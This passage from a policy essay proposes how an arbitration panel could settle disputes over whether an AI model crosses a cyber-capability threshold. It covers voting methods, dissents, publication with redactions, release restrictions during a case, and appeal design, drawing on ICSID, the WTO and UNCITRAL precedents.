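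Some dissents turn out to be right. *Dissenting Opinions in International Arbitration* (Mosk and Ginsburg, 1999) gives the example of Justice Harlan, who dissented when the US Supreme Court approved racial segregation in 1896. His reasoning helped form the basis of the court's 1954 ruling against segregated schools. Investment tribunals have rarely used earlier dissents in this way. Van den Berg found only one award that referred to an earlier dissent, and Brower and Rosenberg found two more. In AI disputes, a new test could show within months that a dissenter was right.

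Finally, a split vote shows how uncertain the answer is. In the neutral panel of five described earlier, each member has an independent 75 per cent chance of being right. If both answers seemed equally likely at first, a 5–0 ruling is right 99.6 per cent of the time, a 4–1 ruling 96 per cent and a 3–2 ruling only 75 per cent. About a third of rulings would be 3–2. A regulator that sees only "above the threshold" would treat all these rulings alike. Real panel members make some of the same mistakes as one another, so a unanimous ruling deserves less confidence than this calculation suggests.

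### Voting on one question at a time

The panel must also decide whether its members vote on each question or only on the outcome. Rogers points to the "doctrinal paradox", in which the same group reaches opposite results under the two methods.

In the worked case, assume that the neutral retest gave an average of 44 with one attempt per task and 52 with five. The model is above the threshold only if the framework covers repeated attempts and a realistic attacker would get five of them. The members might answer as follows:

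| Member | Does the framework cover repeated attempts? | Would the attacker get five? | Member's own conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | Yes | No | Below |
| Former developer employee | No | No | Below |
| Former evaluator employee | Yes | Yes | Above |
| Measurement specialist | Yes | Yes | Above |
| Penetration tester | No | Yes | Below |
| **Majority** | **Yes, 3–2** | **Yes, 3–2** | **Below, 3–2** |

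A majority answers yes to each question, which puts the model above the threshold. But if the members voted only on the outcome, they would clear the model by three votes to two.

Which method is more accurate depends on the correct answers to the two questions. Assume again that each member is right 75 per cent of the time, but now on each question separately. If both correct answers are yes, voting by question reaches the right result 80 per cent of the time, and voting on the outcome only 62 per cent. If just one correct answer is yes, voting by question is slightly less accurate, at 91 per cent against 95 per cent. Voting by question is therefore better at identifying models that are above the threshold, which matters more if wrongly clearing a model is the worse mistake.

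Voting on each question separately also fits the timetable. The panel has to settle the test conditions by day 13, so it should vote on these two questions then and record the votes. Members who lose a vote should accept the majority's answer when they reach the next question, or the final vote will reopen the earlier ones. One drawback is that a developer could lose even though most members would have cleared its model. The panel should publish the votes on each question so that everyone can see how such a result came about.

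### Five ways to record disagreement

*A Defense of Dissents in Investment Arbitration* (Martinez-Fraga and Samra, 2012) describes three ways courts have issued opinions: each judge gives a separate opinion, the court issues one opinion and hides the vote, or the majority issues an opinion and the other judges may add their own. Chief Justice John Marshall moved the US Supreme Court to a single opinion in the early nineteenth century to strengthen a young institution. The dissent rate stayed below 10 per cent until 1941, after which dissents became common. Martinez-Fraga and Samra argue that the court's authority did not depend simply on how unanimous it was.

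A new AI panel could choose among at least five methods, and could combine some of them.

| Method | What outsiders learn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Signed dissents | Who disagreed and why | Members can advertise to future employers |
| Anonymous dissents | Why someone disagreed | Readers can often guess the author |
| Published vote counts | How divided the panel was | No reasons for anyone to check |
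| A probability from each member | How sure each member was | Suits only questions of fact |
| No dissents | Only the majority's view | Hides doubt and weak reasoning |

Publishing no dissents protects panel members from retaliation and makes a ruling look firmer. The European Court of Justice publishes none, and Peinhardt and Miller report that scholars link this practice to judges' concerns about reappointment. They also cite research suggesting that split decisions by human rights courts may reduce compliance. But if the panel hides a 3–2 split, a regulator may rely on the ruling more than it should.

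Publishing dissents anonymously preserves their reasoning and gives panel members less to gain from writing them. But if a panel had only one penetration tester, everyone would still know who wrote a dissent about how companies detect intruders. *2025 LIDW* (Dumbré and Fuller, 2025) reports that practitioners at a London event that year disagreed about whether to name dissenters.

Vote counts are easier to produce than written reasons or dissents. The Iran–United States Claims Tribunal lets a member record a dissenting vote with or without reasons. For an AI panel, a bare vote is better than silence but gives the parties no reasoning to examine, so members should have to add at least a paragraph of explanation.

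There seems to be no evidence from arbitration on the effects of requiring members to state probabilities, but the method is promising because votes alone can exaggerate or hide disagreement. Under a 10 per cent standard, two members who put the chance of a crossing at 9 and 11 per cent vote on opposite sides, while two who put it at 11 and 95 per cent vote the same way.

The panel should decide by the median probability instead of the average. If the five members say 3, 5, 8, 12 and 30 per cent, the median is 8 and the panel clears the model. The average is 11.6, so using it would let the member at 30 per cent alone change the result, and a member who wanted that result would have a reason to exaggerate. With the median, the panel always reaches the same result as a majority vote in which each member applies the standard honestly.

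Probabilities also let the administrator measure members' judgement. The Brier score, a common measure for forecasts, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If later tests show that a model was below the threshold, a member who had given a 90 per cent probability that it was above scores 0.81, and one who had said 60 per cent scores 0.36. Few members will hear enough cases for their own averages to be reliable, but the panel's combined record could show whether it is generally overconfident. Members should give only votes and reasons on what a framework means, because no test can score those opinions.

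What a panel should publish depends on who appoints its members. If the developer and the evaluator appoint them, members can use signed dissents to seek their next appointment, so the panel should publish only vote counts and unsigned reasons. If an administrator draws members by lot, the panel should publish signed dissents, members' votes on each question, and the probabilities they assign on factual questions, so that readers can see whether former developer employees keep voting for developers.

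### A ruling from a split panel

In the worked case, the hearing is on day 28. The majority circulates its draft on day 30, dissenters circulate theirs on day 31, and both revise on day 32. All opinions are released together on day 33, and nobody may add one later. A dissent can be no longer than the majority's discussion of the same question.

With the votes shown above, the ruling could follow this outline:

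1. **Question and version.** The panel identifies the exact model version and asks whether it solves an average of at least 50 of the 100 tasks under the conditions fixed on day 13.
2. **Result.** The model is above the threshold, so the framework requires the extra safeguards before release.
3. **Meaning of the threshold (3–2).** The majority finds that "solves" includes success on a later attempt, because the framework says it protects against persistent attackers. The penetration tester and the former developer employee dissent. They argue that an informed reader would have expected one attempt per task, as in the developer's earlier published tests.
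4. **The attacker (3–2).** The majority finds that a criminal could try five times against a neglected hospital network without anyone noticing. The chair and the former developer employee dissent, arguing that the threat model describes monitored networks, where a first failure would raise an alarm.
5. **The retest (5–0).** With five attempts, the model averaged 52 over ten runs. The members put the probability that its true average is at least 50 at 85, 88, 90, 90 and 93 per cent. The median, 90 per cent, is far above the 10 per cent standard.
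6. **What would change the ruling.** The panel would reconsider if new evidence showed that typical targets block an attacker after one failure. The ruling does not cover later versions of the model.

A regulator would learn much more from this outline than from a 3–2 vote on the outcome. All five members accept the measurement and disagree only about the text and the attacker, so running the same tasks again would waste money. The developer could do more to prevent the next dispute by specifying in its framework how many attempts count.

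### What to publish

The panel should publish its ruling by default, with cuts only for hazards and trade secrets, as in evaluators' reports. In the worked case, it could divide the material like this:

| Who sees it | Material |
|---|---|
| Everyone | The question, the model version, the result, the votes by name, the reasons and dissents, the average scores and the members' probabilities |
| Everyone, with passages removed | Descriptions of the tasks, the elicitation methods, the grading guide and the developer's filters |
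| The regulator only | The full ruling, transcripts of successful attacks, the results for each task and any technical details that would let someone repeat an attack |
| The panel only | Drafts and notes of its deliberations |

The scores for individual tasks are more sensitive than the average because criminals could use them to learn which kinds of attack the model is good at. If the tests reveal a flaw in real software, the panel should also tell the software's maintainers.

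For each gap in the published text, the panel should state how much is missing and whether the reason is a hazard or a trade secret. Where possible, it should add a harmless summary, such as "The expert obtained five successes with a method that is publicly available," which gives readers the information they need without naming the method. The regulator would receive the full text on the same day and could object to unnecessary cuts.

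The majority should not have the final say over cuts to a dissent, since it could remove the strongest criticism of its own reasoning by calling that criticism hazardous. If the dissenter objects to a cut, the retired judge who decides challenges to members could rule on it within a day, with advice from a cleared security specialist. The rest of the ruling would be published on time, with the disputed passage withheld until the judge decides.

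The panel should sometimes delay publication. If it finds that a model already on sale crosses the threshold, announcing this before the safeguards are ready could attract attackers. The panel should still send the ruling to the regulator immediately, but hold the public version until the safeguards work or 30 days have passed, whichever comes first. In the worked case the model is unreleased, so the panel can publish on day 33.

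## Restrictions on the model during the case, and appeals

The panel in the worked case rules on day 33, nine days before the planned release. A late challenge, a slow retest or an appeal could easily use up those nine days, and the developer would then want to release a model that may be above the threshold. The rules should specify in advance what the developer may do while the case is open, because this affects who gains from a slow case.

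### Release, limited release or delay

If a developer can release its model on schedule before the case is decided, it gains from every delay. It can hand over logs late and argue about each detail of the retest plan, and millions of people may be using the model by the time the panel rules. If the release has to wait for the ruling, delay does the evaluator little harm and may help the developer's rivals.

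Under a limited release, the developer offers the model only to vetted customers, through its own servers. Both sides then have a reason to finish the case quickly, because the developer wants to sell to the rest of its market and the evaluator wants stronger safeguards for the customers who already have access.

Limited release is also often the least costly default. Suppose a full release is worth $1 million a day to the developer and its customers, and a model above the threshold does an expected $10 million of damage for each day it is fully available. A limited release provides 60 per cent of the value and 10 per cent of the damage. If *p* is the probability that the model is above the threshold, the net value per day in millions of dollars is:

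| Default | Formula | *p* = 2% | *p* = 30% | *p* = 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | 1 − 10*p* | 0.80 | −2.00 | −7.00 |
| Limited release | 0.6 − *p* | 0.58 | 0.30 | −0.20 |
| Delay | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Limited release is best when *p* is between about 4 and 60 per cent, which probably covers most disputes in which both sides have documented results. But this range depends on careful vetting. If a limited release allowed half the damage instead of a tenth, it would be best only between 8 and 12 per cent.

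Limited release should therefore be the default for models that run on the developer's own servers. A developer that plans to publish the weights should have to wait, since it cannot restrict who copies them. If the disputed safeguards are ready, the developer should be allowed to release the model to everyone with those safeguards on. This would be a small burden in the worked case, because the dispute is only about whether the framework requires the safeguards.

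The restrictions should also cover use inside the company. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) point out in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that developers use frontier models internally before release, and that recent high-profile incidents involved unreleased models. During a case, the developer could continue research and safety tests but should not let the model act on the open internet without live monitoring.

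### A timetable in days

Investment cases are far too slow to serve as a template. They typically take three to five years from filing to award, and an annulment often adds about two more. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and had replaced it twice by early December, with Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2. At that pace, a company would release about twenty versions during a four-year case.

Here is how the restrictions and a short appeal could fit into the six weeks of the worked case:

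| Day | Step | What the developer may do with the model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The administrator draws the panel | Research, safety tests and monitored internal use |
| 7 | The panel starts work and reviews the restrictions | The same, plus trials with vetted customers if the panel agrees |
| 25 | Both sides see the draft retest results, and the panel reviews the restrictions again | The panel may end the trials or widen them |
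| 33 | The panel rules that the model is above the threshold | No outside use without the extra safeguards |
| 35 | Deadline for an appeal | The same |
| 36 | The administrator draws new members to hear the appeal | The same |
| 37 | The other side replies in writing | The same |
| 39 | The appeal members hold a short hearing | The same |
| 41 | They rule | The outcome of the appeal decides |
| 42 | Planned release | Full release with the safeguards, or without them if the appeal succeeded |

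An eight-day appeal is realistic only if it needs no new tests. If the case runs past day 42, the developer can begin a limited release, unless the panel has already ruled against it.

The developer should start building the safeguards before the panel rules. If they take two weeks to build, starting on day 33 means they will be ready on day 47, and waiting for the appeal to end means they will be ready on day 55. A developer that starts by day 28 can release on time whatever the outcome, and risks only building a filter it turns out not to need.

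Investment tribunals can also recommend temporary measures to protect a party's rights until the award. UNCITRAL's draft statute for an appeals court, circulated in October 2025, leaves open whether parties could appeal against such measures immediately. An AI panel should not allow immediate appeals, since an appeal about the restrictions could take as long as the rest of the case. The two scheduled reviews give the developer a quicker way to object.

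### Restrictions during an appeal

Bodkin and colleagues' October 2026 proposal for comprehension audits includes a strict rule on appeals. In these audits, independent auditors question the people responsible for a piece of AI research to check that they understand it, because AI now writes much of the code. The researchers must answer without using AI. If they fail, the company must pause any release that depends on the work, and any internal use, until the researchers have filled the gap in their understanding.

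The company can appeal to a review board, but the restrictions stay in force unless the researchers fix the problem or the board changes them. The company also cannot avoid restrictions by stalling, because if the meeting with the auditors does not take place by the deadline, the grade is "Unable to Assess", which brings the same restrictions as a failure until the meeting happens.

No developer appears to have tried comprehension audits, and the pilot that Bodkin and colleagues suggest would not include binding restrictions, so there is no evidence yet of how companies would respond. But the reasoning applies equally well to a capability dispute. If an appeal cannot delay the restrictions, a developer has much less reason to file one it expects to lose.

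Investment arbitration is more lenient toward the losing party. A party that asks ICSID to annul an award can also ask for a stay, which stops the winner from collecting payment until the annulment committee decides. Committees sometimes attach conditions, and the law firm LALIVE (2024) notes that they ended just under half of these conditional stays because the party had not met the conditions. UNCITRAL's draft would go further and make an award non-binding as soon as the registrar registered an appeal. These rules are reasonable for money, because a state can pay late with interest, but a later payment can't undo a cyberattack.

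In the comprehension audit, the review board would rely mainly on the record of the original meeting, because a second examination would give the researchers time to study. That concern does not apply to a fixed version of a model, which cannot study between tests, so the only reason to limit its retests is the risk of a lucky result.

The panel also needs a rule for when the evaluator appeals a ruling that clears the model. The developer should be able to release the model on its own servers, where it can still add safeguards or withdraw access, but it should not publish the weights until the appeal ends.

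### Five ways to review a ruling

| Route | What the reviewers can correct | Main weakness for AI disputes |
|---|---|---|
| No appeal | Nothing | Mistakes stand, even obvious ones |
| Annulment | Serious faults in the procedure | A fair procedure can still produce the wrong answer |
| Full appeal | Errors of law and at least some errors of fact | The reviewers may overturn correct rulings |
| Rehearing on new test results | The result itself | A losing party may keep testing until it gets a lucky result |
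| Court review | Whatever the law or contract allows | Courts are slow and have little technical knowledge |

### Annulment at ICSID

ICSID allows annulment but no appeal. A new committee of three can annul an award on five grounds: the tribunal was improperly formed, it manifestly exceeded its powers, a member was corrupt, the tribunal seriously departed from a fundamental rule of procedure, or it failed to give reasons. ICSID's *Background Paper on Annulment* says the ICSID Convention's drafters deliberately kept this review narrow because they wanted awards to be final.

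Losing parties tend to use every ground that might work. Mondaq's *ICSID Updates Guidance on Annulment of Investment Arbitration Awards* reports that in 125 annulment decisions, parties relied on excess of powers 121 times, missing reasons 115 times and a serious procedural departure 99 times. According to ICSID, states filed 57 per cent of the applications, investors filed 38 per cent, and both filed in the remaining 5 per cent of proceedings.

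Few applications to annul an award succeed. By the end of 2025, tribunals had issued 523 awards under the ICSID Convention, and committees had annulled nine in full and 17 in part (ICSID, 2026). That is 5 per cent of all awards, or 18 per cent of the 145 applications that committees decided. Another 48 proceedings ended without a decision. Full or partial annulment has also become less common, falling from eight of 21 decisions between 2001 and 2010 to 14 of 119 since then.

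Committees do not check whether awards were right, so these low rates do not show that they were. In 2007, a committee reviewing *CMS v. Argentina* criticised the tribunal for serious errors of law in rejecting Argentina's defence that it had acted out of necessity during an economic crisis. The committee said it would have had to reconsider the award if it had been a court of appeal, but it was not one, and Argentina still owed about $133 million.

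An AI panel needs something like annulment for faults such as an undisclosed conflict of interest, which led to the annulment of the Eiser award. But annulment would not help a developer who thinks the panel misread the framework, or an evaluator who thinks it allowed too few attempts. If both sides had a proper hearing and the panel explained its decision, an annulment committee would have no ground to intervene.

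### How the WTO lost its Appellate Body

The collapse of the World Trade Organization's appeal system shows what can happen when one party can disable the reviewers. In disputes between governments, a panel ruled first, and either government could then appeal on points of law to the seven-member Appellate Body. Each appeal needed at least three members, but the United States has blocked new appointments, and the body has had too few members to hear appeals since December 2019.

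American officials complained that the Appellate Body had exceeded its role. According to Japan's trade ministry, METI, their criticisms included that it ignored the 90-day deadline for deciding appeals, gave opinions on questions that a case did not require it to answer, and treated its own reports as precedents. WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Colombia, on behalf of 132 members, asked for the 102nd time to start filling the body's vacancies, and the United States again refused. The United States had recently identified 56 examples of what it considers the body's departures from the WTO agreements.

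The loss of the WTO's Appellate Body removed the chance to correct mistakes and also gave losing governments a way to block rulings. They can still file an appeal, although nobody can hear it, and an appealed ruling does not take effect. *Appeals after the Appellate Body* explains that the WTO authorises remedies only after a dispute has gone through the full appeals process, and that those remedies cover only the future. A losing government can therefore appeal "into the void" and carry on as before without penalty.

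*In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional* (Kanth, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the United States appealed against a ruling on its clean-energy tax credits at the same meeting where it blocked new appointments to that body for the 95th time.

In April 2020, nineteen WTO members announced a replacement, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement. Under it, they agree to send appeals in disputes among themselves to arbitrators for as long as the Appellate Body cannot hear them. *The WTO's Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA)* (Pauwelyn, 2023) describes how it works in light of its first award. In that case, about Colombian duties on frozen fries from Europe, the arbitrators ruled within 90 days. But the arrangement binds only governments that join, and the United States has not joined. WTO members are also discussing making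 panel reports final, which would be a simpler remedy.

A panel for AI disputes can avoid this problem with two rules. The administrator should draw appeal members by lot from the roster, so that no company or government can keep the seats empty. If the appeal members have not ruled by their deadline, the first ruling should become final. An unheard appeal would then leave the restrictions in place, whereas under the WTO's rules it lifts the obligation to comply.

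### The UNCITRAL proposal in 2026

UNCITRAL's draft appeals court for investment disputes would let losing parties challenge awards on much broader grounds than annulment does. They could appeal any error in interpreting or applying the law, but an error of fact only if it was "manifest" or apparent on its face. The appeal judges could change the award, find new facts if necessary, or send the case back to the first tribunal. A party could then appeal again if the tribunal had not followed the judges' instructions.

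The distinction between law and fact would suit an AI panel, because appeal members can reread a framework in a day but cannot easily repeat a ten-day test. However, the draft's deadlines would be too long. A party would have 120 days to appeal, and the judges would have a provisional 180 days to decide after the last written submission. An appeal could therefore take 300 days, plus the time needed to write the submissions.

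Governments have not agreed to create this court, which is separate from the standing first-instance tribunal discussed earlier. UNCITRAL's *Report of Working Group III (Investor-State Dispute Settlement Reform)* (2026) records that delegates at the March session discussed the court's design without committing to create it. They generally agreed that it could hear appeals against ICSID and other awards, and that an appeal should replace every other remedy once the parties have consented to it.

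The ICSID Convention rules out appeals, so states that want them would have to change the Convention among themselves, and ICSID's secretariat took no position on whether they can. National courts can also set aside awards made outside ICSID. Delegates therefore considered requiring such arbitrations to have their legal seat in a country that has joined the new court and whose law rules out separate court challenges. They disagreed about whether the new court should hear only disputes based on treaties, or also those based on contracts and national laws.

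Discussions continued in September at an informal meeting in Viet Nam, which the international mediation body IOMed (2026) attended as an observer. The working group plans to return to the draft in January 2027 and to finish its text in March if it makes enough progress. Designers of an AI panel can borrow from the draft now, but it has not been ratified, so there will be no evidence for years about how well it works.

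### New test results and the courts

Rehearings matter more in AI disputes than in investment arbitration because new evidence appears more often. ICSID lets a party ask for a revision if it discovers a decisive fact it could not reasonably have known before the award, but such facts are rare when a case concerns events from several years ago. In an AI dispute, someone may find a better way to draw out the model's abilities a week after the ruling. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and recommend that major changes and serious incidents trigger a new review.

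The original panel should hear the new evidence, because its members already know the case. The party asking for a rehearing should have to present a new method or identify a specific error in the retest, and show that the new result would change the ruling. In the worked case, a publicly available tool that raises the model's average from 52 to 60 would not justify a rehearing, because the model is already above the threshold.

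Rehearings matter most after the panel has cleared a model. A developer whose model is restricted will look for new evidence unprompted, but there may be no one paid to keep testing a cleared model. The levy that funds the panel could also pay for one more test, perhaps three months after release, using the techniques available by then.

Courts can provide a slower check on the panel. They already review investment awards made outside ICSID, and Gherson's *Annulment of ICSID and non-ICSID investor-State arbitration awards* (2025) describes a study of 170 such proceedings. The law that governs the panel determines how closely a court could examine an AI ruling. Under the US Federal Arbitration Act, a court can cancel an award for faults such as corruption or excess of powers, but not because the arbitrators misread a contract. The US Supreme Court decided in *Hall Street v. Mattel* (2008)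 that parties cannot agree to broader review under that Act.

California law is more flexible. In 2008 the state's Supreme Court held in *Cable Connection v. DIRECTV* that parties can agree to let a state court correct an arbitrator's legal errors if their contract makes this clear. A developer and an evaluator could therefore choose California's arbitration law and agree that a court may review how the panel interpreted a threshold. The review would probably take months, so the panel's ruling should stay in force unless a judge suspends it.

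### When appeals reduce mistakes

Appeals correct some wrong rulings but also overturn some right ones. In a hypothetical set of 100 cases, half involve models above the threshold. The first panel is wrong 15 per cent of the time in each half, so it wrongly clears 7.5 dangerous models and wrongly restricts 7.5 safe ones. On appeal, reviewers correct 70 per cent of wrong rulings and overturn 10 per cent of right ones.

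If the losing side appeals all 100 rulings, the reviewers correct 10.5 of the 15 wrong ones but overturn 8.5 of the 85 right ones. The number of wrong rulings falls only from 15 to 13.

The effect of appeals depends on who brings them. Developers will appeal only against restrictions. If nobody else appeals, wrongful restrictions fall from 7.5 to 2.25, because the reviewers correct 70 per cent of them. But the reviewers also overturn 10 per cent of the 42.5 correct restrictions, so wrongful clearances rise from 7.5 to 11.75. The last column below shows the total loss if a wrongful clearance is nine times as bad as a wrongful restriction.

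| Who appeals | Wrongful restrictions | Wrongful clearances | All mistakes | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 7.5 | 7.5 | 15 | 75 |
| Both sides, whenever they lose | 6.5 | 6.5 | 13 | 65 |
| Only developers | 2.25 | 11.75 | 14 | 108 |
| Only evaluators | 11.75 | 2.25 | 14 | 32 |
| Developers always, evaluators half the time | 4.4 | 9.1 | 13.5 | 86.5 |

Giving only developers a right of appeal would be better than having no appeals only if a wrongful clearance is less than about 1.24 times as bad as a wrongful restriction (5.25 ÷ 4.25). Giving both sides the same formal right is not enough, because a small evaluator may lack the money to appeal or may worry about losing access to the next model. With the nine-to-one weighting, evaluators would have to appeal against at least 77 per cent of clearances for the system to do better than having no appeals.

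Letting only evaluators appeal produces the lowest weighted loss in the table, but developers would be unlikely to agree to it. It would also duplicate the caution already built into a 10 per cent standard of proof. A panel that follows that standard restricts models on fairly weak evidence, so it should make fewer wrongful clearances and more wrongful restrictions than this example assumes.

### Which rulings to review

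It would be better to limit which rulings can be appealed. If the first panel is wrong with probability *e*, and the reviewers correct a share *c* of wrong rulings and overturn a share *o* of right ones, appeals reduce mistakes only when

*e* > *o* / (*c* + *o*)

With the figures above, appeals reduce errors only if the first panel is wrong more than 12.5 per cent of the time. Under the earlier assumptions, a panel of one lawyer and four specialists is wrong on about 5 per cent of technical questions and 23 per cent of questions of wording. Appealing every ruling would raise the error rate on technical questions to 11 per cent but lower it on wording to about 15 per cent. This supports a broad right of appeal on what a threshold means and a narrow one on the measurement.

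The size of the majority is also a useful guide to which rulings to review. On the neutral panel of five described earlier, most mistakes are in 3–2 rulings. Reviewing every ruling would raise the overall error rate from 10.4 to 12.1 per cent, while reviewing only the 3–2 rulings would lower it to 6.8 per cent. The parties should still be able to challenge the other rulings for procedural faults, or reopen them with new test results.

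The administrator could automatically send every 3–2 vote that affects the outcome to appeal, so that an evaluator wouldn't have to choose between accepting a doubtful clearance and annoying the developer. The levy could cover the cost of these appeals. A regulator should also be able to appeal on the same grounds as the parties, because it can act for the people a cyberattack would harm.

In the worked case, both 3–2 votes would go to appeal. Three new lawyers could review what the framework's wording covers, and three new security specialists could review how many attempts an attacker would get. If each reviewer is right 85 per cent of the time on their own subject, each group would reach the right answer about 94 per cent of the time.

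The developer could release the model without the extra safeguards if either of the two answers changed. Even if the first panel was right about both, there is an 11 or 12 per cent chance that at least one group of reviewers would wrongly disagree. The evaluator could still ask for a rehearing if later evidence showed, for example, that attackers routinely get five attempts at the hospital networks in the threat model.
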